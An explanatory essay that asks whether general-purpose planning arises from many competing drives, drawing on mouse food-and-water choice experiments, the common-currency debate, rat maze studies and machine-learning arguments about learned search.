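# Many evolved drives and a single training loss as sources of an agent's goals

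## Drives, training losses and planners that can serve any goal

Many drives influence what an animal does, including hunger, thirst, fear, lust, curiosity and, in social species, a concern for rank. For an artificial neural network, a training program usually adjusts the internal weights a little at a time to lower a single number, the training loss. Researchers in neuroscience, philosophy and machine learning study how each arrangement shapes the goals an agent ends up with. People can take up almost any goal someone gives them, including goals nobody had a thousand years ago, and plan how to achieve it. One hypothesis is that this ability arose because many drives shared one body, which needed a planner that could work for whichever drive was strongest at the time. If that is right, a system trained on a single loss does not need such a planner, and there is little reason to expect it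 to develop one.

A young chemist at a conference might be hungry shortly before noon because she skipped breakfast. She also wants the senior people in her field to think well of her, and one of them is standing alone by the coffee. Across the hall is a poster with a result that makes no sense to her, which she has been puzzling over since ten o'clock. She can't pursue all three at once. By contrast, a language model in its most basic form is a network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training changed its weights only to improve those probabilities.

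### Drives and set points

A drive is an evolved source of motivation, such as hunger or curiosity, that makes some outcomes worth pursuing. How many drives humans have depends on how finely one divides them. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* describes a 128-item questionnaire by Reiss and Havercamp that measures sixteen motives. These include the chemist's three drives, listed as eating, status and curiosity, as well as others such as vengeance, saving and the wish for order.

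According to *Humans have a basic physical and psychological need to move the body*, a shortage of energy produces the unpleasant feeling of hunger, which draws attention to food and motivates a person to get it. Eating removes both the shortage and the motivation. Thirst works the same way with water. Such drives are homeostatic, meaning that they grow as a bodily variable moves away from its set point, the value at which the body regulates it, and fade as the variable returns. *How Micronutrient Status May Affect Eating Behavior* credits Cannon with coining the word "homeostasis" in 1929. It notes that theories of food intake allow the set point to be more or less flexible, so it may change during a person's life.

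The idea has a simple mathematical form. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, a study of salt appetite, writes the drive as a function $D$ of the internal state, with its only minimum at the set point. If the body is in state $H_t$ and some outcome changes that state by $K_t$, the reward is the fall in the drive:

$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

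In the simplest version, $D$ is the distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 10 and the body is at 4. A meal that adds 3 cuts the distance from 6 to 3, so the reward is 3. If the body is already at 10, the same meal takes it to 13, and the reward is −3.

Status is harder to fit into this scheme. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people give someone, and concludes from a wide review that the desire for it is a basic motive, distinct from the wish to belong. *Be careful what you wish for* points out that people differ in how much status they want. A meal settles the chemist's hunger for some hours, but it is hard to name an amount of admiration that would settle her desire for status. If she wants to stand above her colleagues, the target moves whenever they rise. Some theorists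 do give social needs set points. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, for example, treats them as deficits alongside metabolic and thermal ones. But a theorist can always posit a set point. Physiologists can measure the variable that thirst regulates without first asking what the animal wants, and nobody has an equivalent measurement for status.

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether curiosity fades when there is nothing left to learn. They had 63 volunteers search a maze of 61 images for a cash prize in five rounds. One choice in the maze led into a region of fifty images that followed one another at random and never held a prize. An agent that explores to gain information should visit this region less and less, because it soon has nothing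 more to learn there. The participants who had found only the smallest prize, and so had most reason to keep looking, searched for about as long in the later rounds as in the earlier ones. A model based on novelty-seeking matched people's choices better than models based on seeking surprise or information gain. The evidence for "no decline" is modest (a Bayes factor of 3.7), five rounds is a short time, and people explored less when the prize they already had was larger. The experiment therefore does not prove that curiosity lacks a set point, but the pattern differs from that of hunger, which falls after a meal.

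### Loss, reward and goal structure

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a single number, the training loss. For the language model, the loss is higher when the network gave less probability to the token that came next. If that probability was $p$, the loss on the token is $-\log p$, which is about 0.7 when $p$ is one half and about 4.6 when $p$ is one in a hundred. Gradient descent, the usual training method, computes how a tiny change in each weight would alter the average loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

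Reward is a number that scores behaviour, and training uses it to reinforce whatever led to the score. A points total in a video game can serve as reward, and so can a human rater's verdict on a chatbot's answer. Calculating the next-token loss requires the right answer at every step, whereas a reward can arrive after a thousand moves with no indication of which ones mattered. In the formula for salt appetite, a fall in the animal's drives serves as its reward, as points do for a game-playing network.

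An agent's goal structure consists of what goals it has, how many there are, how it ranks them or trades them off, and how they connect to its planning. The chemist would give up lunch for a good conversation but would not fast for a week for one. She can also plan for both goals at once, by asking the professor whether he has eaten. We can't infer any of this from a list of her drives, just as we can't infer a network's goal structure from its loss.

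Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to an agent's drives. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, is part of the online supplement to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Their point about curiosity, which does not depend on that conclusion, is that a mind with no taste for discovery could still investigate odd noises and discoloured patches of ground because it had estimated how often such checks turn up something useful. Exploration is therefore weak evidence of a curiosity drive. The same page describes a mind that wants two hundred unrelated things and adds them all into one score, a method known as scalarisation, so an agent can have many wants without those wants competing for control.

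### Matching the levels

Contrasting a human's many drives with a network's single loss is partly a mistake, because it compares a result with a cause. The drives are a product of natural selection, while the loss is the criterion used in the training process that shaped the network.

Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, distinguishes an outer algorithm from the inner algorithm it edits. When engineers train a network to play Pac-Man, the learning procedure is the outer algorithm and the player is the inner one. Natural selection likewise edits the brain, through the genome. The agent often also learns from a signal within a single life or training run, which gives three levels to compare: the outer process, the signal and the finished agent.

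| Level | Animal | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process and its criterion | Natural selection; reproductive success | Gradient descent; training loss |
| Signal that teaches within a life or a training run | Drives, and relief from them | Reward, where training includes one |
| What the agent comes to pursue | Learned goals, such as this professor's good opinion | Learned goals, if it has any |

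Evolution and machine training can each be described by a single outer criterion. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself, which a biologist can write as one quantity, just as an engineer can write down a loss. The many human motives appear one level down, among the drives that selection produced. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes how the two levels relate: a slow outer loss such as reproductive fitness, reliable but inefficient to learn from, trains and constrains a fast inner one that is easier to learn from but may mislead. The inner signal can drift well away from the outer criterion. Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, on the site Read the Sequences, uses taste buds as an example. They steered our ancestors towards sugar and fat when both were scarce, and they still do so now that ice cream is cheap and the extra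 calories do harm. Someone deliberately maximising their genes' success would not eat a cookie unless they were starving.

A similar gap separates the middle row from the bottom one. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* points out that natural selection instilled hunger, but not the behaviour of opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese, which had to be worked out on the spot. The chemist's goal of reaching the buffet before the queue forms is learned in this sense.

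*The Evolution Argument Sucks* disputes the top row, objecting that evolution is not a person and has no goals, so calling it a loss function is only a way of describing it. That is fair, but the comparison needs only a description. Evolution and training can both be described in terms of a single criterion, so that can't be what distinguishes them.

The harder problem is that gradient descent does two jobs. It shapes the network from nothing, as selection shaped the brain, and it also does the fine-grained learning that an animal does within its own life. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stresses that these jobs are far apart in biology, where an animal's brain goes through billions of learning steps for each small change that selection makes. Byrnes expects engineers to design the learning algorithm of a human-level AI themselves instead of leaving it to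 an automated search. He therefore matches the human genome to the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained network. Selection's counterpart is then the engineering team. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare developers to selection, in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, but they draw the opposite conclusion. In their account, developers exert pressure without designing the result, and the network picks up many shallow impulses on the way, somewhat as a squirrel did. *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* replies that training a model for a particular task is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection.

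Under Byrnes's matching, the contrast between many drives and one loss regains some force, because each is a signal that teaches a single learner. But the next-token loss is a poor match for hunger. Byrnes describes the brain's main learning system as one that builds a predictive model of the world and also takes in rewards, and a loss on predictions seems much closer to the model-building than to the rewards. Under either matching, the teaching signals still differ, because evolution left humans with many drives, while a network has only the reward terms its designers wrote, often one and sometimes none. This difference matters if it changes the resulting goals and planning.

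### A planner that accepts any goal

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (August 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, describes a planner that can work towards many different goals. His opening example is a man called Benito, who over a couple of years had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas, moderate online debates and settle a neighbour's complaint about a party. Most of these jobs came up only once, and he did them decently. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range, though not necessarily every possible one, and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition doesn't include gathering information, building a world model (an internal representation that predicts what will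 follow from an action) or carrying out the plan.

The most important property of such a process is that it is retargetable. Given a new goal, it plans for that one instead, as a route-finder does when someone types in another destination. A plainer name for such a process is "goal-neutral planner". The definition is imprecise about borderline cases. Oliver Sourbut objected in a comment under Wentworth's post that it seems to include a formula that solves one class of equations in a single step.

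A planner of this kind needs heuristics to avoid trying every possible plan. Wentworth argues that these heuristics depend mostly on the environment rather than on particular goals. If the chemist has twenty minutes until the next talk, checking the time first helps her narrow her options whether she is planning lunch, a conversation or a visit to the poster. There are also general methods for producing heuristics, such as dropping most of a problem's constraints, solving what remains and using the answer as a guide. In a maze, for example, a planner can ignore the walls when measuring its distance to the exit, then prefer paths that shorten that distance.

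Wentworth's argument for why training or evolution would produce a planner that can serve any goal builds on the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* and starts from a bias towards compact solutions. If a behaviour needs only some of a network's weights, the remaining weights can take any values, so the behaviour fills a larger share of the space of possible networks and training is more likely to find it. A system that must handle many different problems can store a separate routine for each or one routine that works for all, and the single routine is more compact. The case is stronger because planning can be recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento first, and the same procedure can do both if it accepts any pair of endpoints.

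In Wentworth's argument, the variety of goals comes from the problems an agent faces, not from its drives. Because problems break down recursively into subproblems, even an agent with one final goal meets many goals along the way. If Wentworth is right, a creature that cared only about food, in a complicated enough world, would face the same pressure towards a reusable planner as the chemist's ancestors did.

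The weak point is the bias towards compactness. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) had already attacked that step, and Wentworth's post is partly a reply. Vendrov argues that short programs appeal to human programmers because a programmer's time costs more than a computer's. The shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it at random until it is in order, which is too slow to be practical. A network has a fixed amount of computation, perhaps fifty steps in sequence and a limited memory for intermediate results. Search uses up that computation, and a bundle of specialised rules might make better use of it. Vendrov also doubts that gradient descent favours short descriptions. He thinks it favours weights of small total size, which is a different property.

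In an unresolved exchange in the comments under Wentworth's post, Vendrov proposed a test. If most of a large model's weights were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 ten- or a hundredfold. Vendrov's rough estimate at the time was that they managed about twofold before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution with half of its directions free is already very broad, and that the free directions need not line up with individual weights that someone could delete. Bushnaq also had early mathematical results suggesting that networks with fewer independent features sit in broader optima, which would tie small weights more closely to simple descriptions.

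Part of Wentworth's argument persuaded Vendrov, who wrote that the existence of general methods for generating heuristics was a strong reason to expect search inside trained systems. Vendrov remained doubtful about recursion, because a transformer, the design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers and cannot loop. This limit is now less strict, because current models write out intermediate steps and read them back.

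One of Vendrov's caveats is that evolution selects for short programs because the instructions for building a brain must fit in a small genome, while gradient descent has no such limit. If animals turned out to have goal-neutral planners and networks did not, the cause could therefore be the size of the genome rather than the number of drives.

Thane Ruthenis offered a reason for generality that doesn't depend on a bias towards compactness. Agents in the real world often meet new situations, for which they cannot have memorised a response. When failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure for generality. Wentworth agreed that the post had missed this point. Ruthenis noted that the argument also applies to machine learning when training rarely repeats an example.

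### The hypothesis in three parts

The claim that general planning comes from crowded drives runs together three statements, and they can fail separately:

1. Many drives in one body require arbitration, a process that settles which of them controls action now.
2. Arbitration favours a shared, goal-neutral planner.
3. Nothing else produces one.

The argument that many drives require arbitration starts from anatomy. All the chemist's drives must act through the same motor neurons, which carry every command to her muscles and which physiologists call the final common path. Evidence that animals with two pressing needs commit to one and switch in an orderly way would support the claim. The support would be stronger if an experimenter could find the process in the brain and alter it to change which need the animal acts on. An agent that kept several bodily variables in range without such a process,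 perhaps because each need had its own organs to act through, would count against the claim. A network with one reward may also have to settle conflicts between habits, in which case many drives are only one of the things that make arbitration necessary.

It is less certain that arbitration leads to a planner. A very simple arbiter could let the strongest drive trigger its own habits, so that a hungry animal goes where it has found food before and a thirsty one goes where it has found water, without any planning. In Ruthenis's *Value Formation*, a theoretical model of how agents acquire values, the agent starts as a collection of heuristics, each a rule that recommends actions in certain circumstances. When two heuristics conflict, a shared channel that carries the strength of each one's activation can settle which of them acts. A general planner later connects to that channel and takes its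 problems from the heuristics. The model assumes that this planner appears because the environment is too complex for fixed rules, rather than deriving it from the conflict, which only supplies a place to connect it. Moreover, the heuristics could come from gradient descent on a single reward.

A good test of this step would therefore hold the environment fixed and vary the number of competing drives. It would strongly support the claim if agents with more drives developed planners that they could use for a new goal without relearning. An animal that plans for a need it does not currently feel would be weaker evidence, since habits tied to current hunger could not produce that behavior. Agents that balanced many needs well by rule or habit alone would be evidence against the claim.

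The claim that only competing drives produce a goal-neutral planner is the boldest of the three and the easiest to refute, because one clear counterexample would be enough. That would be a system with one training criterion and no competing drives that can plan for a different goal when someone changes the goal but not the weights. A network that looks many moves ahead in pursuit of one fixed goal would not qualify, though how it handled subgoals would still be informative. A proof that varied tasks are enough by themselves would also be strong evidence against the claim. The only possible evidence for it is repeated failure, in which systems with one criterion, varied problems and plenty of training keep ending up with special-purpose rules. A language model that planned for any goal would not quite settle the question, because it learned from text by people who have many drives and might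 have picked up their way of planning. A network that learned a game from scratch, with no human examples, would be a cleaner test.

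## Hungry and thirsty mice choosing between food and water

The argument that rival demands on one body need settling goes back to experiments on reflexes. In *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* (1906), the English physiologist Charles Sherrington described dogs whose spinal cords he had cut off from the brain. Rubbing a dog's flank made a hind leg scratch in a steady rhythm, and pricking the foot of the same leg made the leg pull up. When Sherrington did both at once, the leg made one movement rather than a blend of the two. Usually it pulled up and the scratching stopped. The two reflexes start from different patches of skin but share what Sherrington named the final common path.

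*Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (Spurrett, 2014) traces an argument back to Sherrington: a bottleneck at the output makes it likely that a brain ranks its options on some unified scale. But the bottleneck doesn't guarantee such a scale. In Sherrington's dogs, one reflex still won even though the brain had no connection to the leg. Spurrett also describes the sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, which eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including the eggs of other slugs. While it lays its own eggs, it releases a hormone that inhibits its mouth, so reproduction wins over feeding without anything in the slug comparing the two. A single hormone can therefore settle a conflict between drives, and only experiments can show how a mammal with two strong needs settles one.

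### Two spouts and one tongue

Aristotle asked whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty, standing midway between food and drink, would stay stuck there. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, now known as Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, recreated this situation with mice. They restricted each mouse's food and water, held its head still and placed two spouts, one for water and one for liquid food, at equal distances from its mouth. They salted the food so that it would do little to relieve thirst and the mice would not drink it merely for the taste.

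At unpredictable intervals the mouse smelled one of two odours. One meant that food and water were both available, and the mouse's first lick decided which it got. Each reward was a drop of about five microlitres. The other odour meant that neither was available. A session ran for hundreds of trials, until the mouse no longer wanted either reward. Fifteen mice completed 22 sessions while short of both food and water.

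To follow the two needs through a session, Richman and colleagues worked backwards. They defined a mouse's thirst at any moment as the number of water drops it would still take before stopping, divided by the median total for such mice, and defined hunger the same way with food. If $T$ is thirst and $H$ is hunger, the relative need is

$$\frac{T-H}{T+H}$$

which runs from −1 for a mouse that is only hungry to +1 for one that is only thirsty. This is a reconstruction from behaviour, with no measurement of the blood or the stomach, so it may miss some of what the mouse felt at the time.

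The mice took one reward many times in a row, then suddenly switched to the other. The lengths of these bouts followed the distribution expected if a mouse had a fixed chance of switching at each choice, fitted at about 6%, which implies an average bout of roughly sixteen choices. How much a mouse had just eaten or drunk did not significantly affect the length of the next bout. The researchers had considered three strategies, and none matched this behavior. A mouse with a hierarchy of needs would satisfy one completely and then turn to the other. A mouse that served whichever need was greater would bring the two level and then alternate regularly. A mouse that chose at random would mix food and water with no pattern.

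Thirstier mice chose water more often, but a mouse's previous choice predicted its next one significantly better than thirst and hunger did together. When the two needs were roughly balanced, mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. They also worked in long bouts with irregular switches in a version where they pressed levers and ran back and forth across a chamber to collect each drop, so the pattern did not depend on holding the mouse's head still.

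Richman and colleagues then created thirst artificially. They used mice with light-sensitive channels in a group of brain cells that normally respond when body fluids become too concentrated, and shone light on those cells for ten seconds at a time. Mice that had eaten and drunk their fill, and had been ignoring the odours, sometimes began to take water. Mice that were only hungry sometimes switched from food to water. The same stimulation sometimes worked and sometimes failed in the same animal. When it worked, the mouse kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. Each of these tests used only two mice, though with more than sixty stimulations apiece. The results suggest that thirst makes a switch more likely without guaranteeing it, and that something other than the thirst signal keeps the mouse choosing water after it has switched.

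The team recorded from many hundreds of neurons at once in seven mice, using four probes that passed through the frontal and motor cortex, the basal ganglia, the thalamus, the hypothalamus and the midbrain. They focused on the second before each odour, when the mouse could not know that a choice was coming. About 20% of the neurons already fired at different rates depending on whether the mouse would later choose food or water. A simple statistical classifier could predict the choice with high accuracy from the activity of all the recorded neurons.

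Two findings suggest that this activity was not just a lingering response to the last reward. It predicted the choice equally well whether or not the previous trial had delivered a reward, and it became an unreliable predictor just before the mouse switched between food and water, when a lingering response should have been as strong as ever. Small movements of the face and body also predicted the choice, but less well than the neurons did. Richman and colleagues concluded that a goal state, a persistent pattern of activity spread over much of the brain, determines which reward the mouse will take when it gets the chance.

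### A landscape with three valleys

Their model of this goal state borrows from the physics of a particle jostled by water molecules. The state of the relevant neurons is a point $x$ on a two-dimensional map with three valleys, one for water, one for food and one for everything else the mouse might do. The height of the ground at $x$ is, in essence,

$$U(x) = -\log\big(s\,T\,\varphi_w(x) + s\,H\,\varphi_f(x) + \varphi_o(x)\big)$$

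where each $\varphi$ is a bell-shaped curve centred on one of the valleys and $s$ sets how much thirst and hunger count relative to other needs. More thirst makes the water valley deeper. Because of the logarithm, doubling a mouse's thirst lowers the floor of that valley by about the same amount whether it was slightly or very thirsty to begin with.

At each small time step $dt$, the point moves by

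$$x_{t+1} = x_t - g\,\nabla U(x_t)\,dt + n\sqrt{dt}\,\varepsilon_t$$

The middle term pulls the point downhill with strength $g$, and the last term adds random noise of strength $n$. The point usually jitters around the bottom of one valley, but occasionally a run of noise carries it over the ridge into another. When the odour arrives, the mouse's choice depends only on which valley the point is in. If it is in the water valley, the mouse drinks, and after a delay its thirst falls a little and the water valley becomes shallower. When the food and water valleys are both shallow, the point spends most of its time in the third valley and the mouse stops responding.

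Suppose a mouse with balanced needs repeats its last choice 92% of the time. Its bouts then average 12.5 drops, and over a long stretch half of its choices are water. If its thirst is 1.0 and its hunger 0.6, its relative need is 0.25. According to the slopes that Richman and colleagues measured, each unit of relative need adds 0.07 to the chance of repeating water and subtracts 0.077 from the chance of repeating food. At a relative need of 0.25, each chance changes by less than two percentage points, so the chance of leaving water falls from 8% to about 6.2% and the chance of leaving food rises from 8% to about 9.9%. Water bouts now average 16 drops and food bouts 10, so about 61% of choices would be water if the needs stayed at those levels. The slope measured directly for water choices, 0.426 per unit, gives almost the same answer. A shift in need that barely changes any single choice can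 therefore considerably change what the mouse takes in over an hour.

The team fitted three numbers, $g$, $n$ and $s$, to the behaviour and then simulated the whole set of sessions 128 times. The simulated bout lengths and choice probabilities closely overlapped with the real ones. The model also implies that a mouse made to wait longer between choices should switch more often, even if its needs have not changed, because the point has had more time to wander, and real mice did switch more often after longer waits. When Richman and colleagues stimulated the thirst cells with no spouts or odours present, brain activity sometimes moved towards the pattern that normally preceded water choices and sometimes showed no obvious change, as in the simulations.

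The model fits artificial thirst less neatly, because the researchers had to multiply $g$ by 3.3 to get the closest match. They also chose the positions and shapes of the valleys for simplicity, and they leave open what in the brain corresponds to a valley getting deeper. Still, the model is a specific account of how the brain could choose between hunger and thirst without a separate part that makes the choice. None of the recorded regions appeared to control switching, although the probes sampled only a small part of the brain. A rival version of the model, in which only an outside push and not internal noise caused switches, matched the neural activity less well.

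### Whether food and water need a common currency

Many neuroscientists think that choosing between unlike options requires a common currency, a single internal scale on which the brain compares them. Spurrett points out that this can mean two things. One is that an observer can describe an animal's choices as if they followed a single scale. The other, which is the claim in dispute, is that the choices depend on a quantity in the animal's brain that represents value.

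Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, argued that orderly choice is possible only if the brain represents every competing option on one dimension. They gave rats a choice between a squirt of sugar solution into the mouth and a train of electrical pulses to a part of the brain where stimulation is strongly rewarding. A tube drained the sugar from each rat's stomach so that the rat never filled up. The rat whose results they plotted worked for trains of 34 or 38 pulses when nothing else was on offer, but gave them up when sugar was the alternative. It was therefore not following a rule such as "take the stimulation whenever it is strong enough".

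They then paired the sugar with a 43-pulse train. The competing train had to rise from 48 pulses to 68 before the rat would give up this bundle, so the rat had in some sense added the two rewards together. This is hard to explain unless sugar and stimulation share some property that the brain can sum.

Bodily needs affected only the natural rewards. Depleting a rat of sodium made salt water far more attractive to it but left the value of the stimulation essentially unchanged. Closing the drain, so that the sugar filled the stomach, made the sugar unappealing and again hardly affected the value of the stimulation. Shizgal and Conover inferred that needs adjust the value of each food early, while the brain still keeps sweet and salty separate, and that the brain later combines the adjusted values into one signal.

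Brain imaging seemed to show where the brain represents value on a common scale. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, combined the results of many studies and found that the main area for this lay in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review that questions the idea of a common currency, activity there and in neighbouring regions follows the subjective value of money, smells, tastes, faces and scenery. In one experiment, it also tracked the rate at which people traded money for the chance to look at attractive faces.

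Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, reply that brain activity can rise and fall with value without representing it, because valuable things also attract attention, prompt vigorous movement and cause surprise. In an early study of monkeys, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. If these neurons represented value in a common currency, they should have responded the same way both times.

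Hayden and Niv also argue that choosing well does not require values. An agent that learns by trial and error to pick among four actions yielding one, two, three and three drops of juice may end up always picking the third, with internal weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Nobody could tell from those weights that the fourth action yields just as much, or that the second yields more than the first. People sometimes behave as if they had learned this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues that Hayden and Niv describe, volunteers learned which of two options rewarded them more often and, separately, which of two others punished them less often. Given a choice between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to take the punishing one. They seem to have learned that it was the right choice in its own pair, rather than what it was worth.

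Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value, their response to two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice, shown together for the first time, should resemble their response to a single offer of 0.2 millilitres. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test. Shizgal and Conover's bundle of sugar and stimulation is a behavioural version of it and remains the best evidence for their view, because explanations based on attention or movement do not obviously predict that rewards will add up.

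In the most recent defence, *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) concedes that people using rules of thumb do not choose directly by value, but argues that value still enters when they learn which rule suits which problem. The agent with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 also depended on a currency while it was learning, since a single total of reward, whatever its sources, determined how each weight changed. Sripada is right, but his argument makes the common-currency claim much weaker, because it would then be true of every network trained on a single reward, whatever happens inside the network when it acts.

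A simple common currency for food and water would not by itself explain the long runs in the mice's choices at the two spouts. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) describes such a currency. It defines motivation as the set point minus the current level, and approximates the utility of a reward as motivation multiplied by the reward's size. Suppose a mouse is short of four units of water and three of food, and is offered one unit of either. Drinking has a utility of 4 and eating a utility of 3, so a mouse that always took the higher would drink. It would then be short of three units of each, and from then on it would alternate. This is the second of the three strategies that Richman and colleagues ruled out. Random errors in the comparison would make the alternation irregular, but they would not produce runs of sixteen. A modeller could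 reproduce the runs by adding a cost for switching, but then each choice would depend mostly on the previous one.

The landscape model has its own shared scale, because thirst and hunger enter the same formula with the same multiplier, but no step in it compares the depths of the two valleys and picks the deeper. An even simpler mechanism might explain the behaviour, with thirst lengthening bouts of drinking and hunger lengthening bouts of eating, without anything converting one into the other. The experiment can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because Richman and colleagues kept every reward the same size and mostly analysed need as a ratio. Varying the amount of water against a fixed amount of food, as Shizgal and Conover varied their pulses, would show whether mice trade one for the other at a consistent rate. The mouse data so far are compatible with a common currency but do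 not require one.

### Later recordings and the limits of a lick

Newer recordings support the idea that needs act on separate signals before those signals converge. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, trained mice to associate one tone with food and another with water. They recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which are important for learning and motivation. In hungry mice, 72% of these neurons responded to both tones, and in thirsty mice 62% did. But hunger strengthened only the response to the food tone, and artificially activating hunger-promoting cells in the hypothalamus had the same effect. If hunger made the dopamine neurons more excitable, both responses should have grown, so it probably acts on the signals before they reach those neurons. Shizgal and Conover had inferred the same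 order from behaviour nearly thirty years earlier.

There is also evidence that hunger and thirst share some activity in the cortex. *Stereotyped goal-directed manifold dynamics in the insular cortex* describes a decoder trained to recognise the outcome of a trial from activity in this region, which is involved in sensing the state of the body. The decoder was trained on thirsty mice working for water. In hungry mice working for food, it was right 67% of the time, where chance was 12–15%. The same method failed on visual areas. Some of the insular activity therefore seems to accompany reward-seeking in general.

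Other parts of the system remain specialised. *Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits* describes separate groups of cells for eating and drinking. In *The parasubthalamic nucleus refeeding ensemble delays feeding initiation and hastens water drinking*, Dunning, Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that cells activated when a hungry mouse eats can delay its next meal and make it drink sooner. Such cells might help a mouse switch from food to water, although the landscape model does not require a dedicated mechanism for this switch.

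Together with Richman and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that an animal with two strong needs must have some way to arbitrate between them. The mice committed to one need at a time, and this commitment was correlated with a goal state shared across many brain regions. The evidence that the goal state causes the choice is less direct, because the researchers changed the state by stimulating thirst, which could also have affected the choice in other ways. They did not shift the state itself towards food or water while leaving the needs unchanged.

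The spout experiments cannot show whether arbitration also favours a planner. Both rewards were a single lick away, so the goal state only had to select one of two practised movements, and two habits would have been enough. Even the mice that ran between levers and ports had practised the same short route for days. To detect planning, an experimenter would have to make the animal work out a new route, or test whether it could use what it had learned under one need to satisfy another.

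## Rats and jays acting on needs they have not felt or do not feel now

Suppose a thirsty rat passes a dish of food every day on its way to water, and one morning it is hungry instead. If it has a goal-neutral planner, it should go straight to the food, because it already knows where the food is and only its goal has changed. If it has only habits, it should keep going to the water until it learns to go to the food. Psychologists have run versions of this test since the 1930s, and the results have varied between animals, and even between different needs in the same animal.

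### Mazes with food on one side and water on the other

Clark Hull, a psychologist who explained learning as the strengthening of habits by reward, first asked whether rats could use their own drives as signals. In his 1933 experiment, two routes led to the same goal box. On days when the rats were hungry, only one route led to food, and on days when they were thirsty, only the other led to water. The rats slowly learned to choose the right route for the day. Robert Leeper (1935) put the food and water in different places, and his rats learned much faster. Neither result requires planning, because a separate habit for each drive could produce it.

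A better test uses a drive that no reward in the maze has ever satisfied. In an experiment published in 1946, Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt trained thirsty rats in a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of one arm and food at the end of the other, so the rats kept coming across food when they were not hungry. Then they let the rats drink and made them hungry, but the rats kept choosing the water arm.

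Six years earlier, Spence and Lippitt had reported the opposite result with rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty during training. Each rat made four runs a day for seven days, two to each arm, and its only reward was returning to a cage with other rats. The researchers then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first run, the hungry rats mostly went to the food and the thirsty rats mostly went to the water, so they could immediately use what they had learned under no strong drive to satisfy either one. But when the researchers swapped the rats' drives the next day, the rats failed to change arms, according to *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a review of the field (Croake, 1973).

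Other laboratories tried both designs. Croake lists six studies in which rats that were full during training later found the right side, and two in which they did not. When rats were trained under one strong drive and tested under another, they found the right side in six studies and failed in eleven. These counts leave out effect sizes, and some of the failures were weak tests, including one with only twelve rats. Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, had already called the results of these two designs highly contradictory.

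Croake suspects that a strong drive distracts rats so much that they do not notice the other reward. An experiment by Walker (1951) suggests that they do notice it, but that habit keeps them from acting on what they know. Walker ran thirsty rats for ten days in a diamond-shaped maze with water on one side and food on the other. By the end, 95% were taking the path to the water. Walker then removed the water and kept running the thirsty rats for another week, until the habit was gone and they chose the two sides equally often. When Walker then made them hungry, they chose the food side significantly more often.

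Thirst also seems to interfere more than hunger does. In experiments by Christie (1952), rats that had learned a maze while hungry found the water once they were thirsty, but rats that had learned it while thirsty could not find the food once they were hungry. Both groups succeeded when Christie let them explore beforehand. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* reports that thirsty rats eat less and hungry rats drink less. This is a further problem for all these studies, because a rat that has gone without water is probably somewhat hungry too, which makes the switch from one drive to the other less complete than the experimenters intended.

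The clearest success in Croake's review involved fear. Tolman and Gleitman (1949) trained 25 rats in a T-shaped maze with food in both end boxes, and had each rat visit each box nine times. They then carried the boxes to another room, where they fed each rat in one box and gave it an electric shock in the other. Two hours later they put the boxes back and let the rats choose. Twenty-two of the 25 turned away from the box where they had been shocked. No rat had ever felt a shock in the maze, so the rats were avoiding danger by using what they had learned there while looking for food. This took little planning, since each rat only had to connect a turn with the box it led to. Leeper had also tried feeding and watering rats in movable boxes, but his rats could not find the right box afterwards.

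### What a lever press is worth

A hungry rat may fail to go to food because it doesn't know where the food is, or because it knows but doesn't treat that food as worth having. Lever experiments can separate these explanations. A rat that presses a lever for food has learned what the lever does, so if its pressing doesn't change when its hunger does, the reason must be how it values the food.

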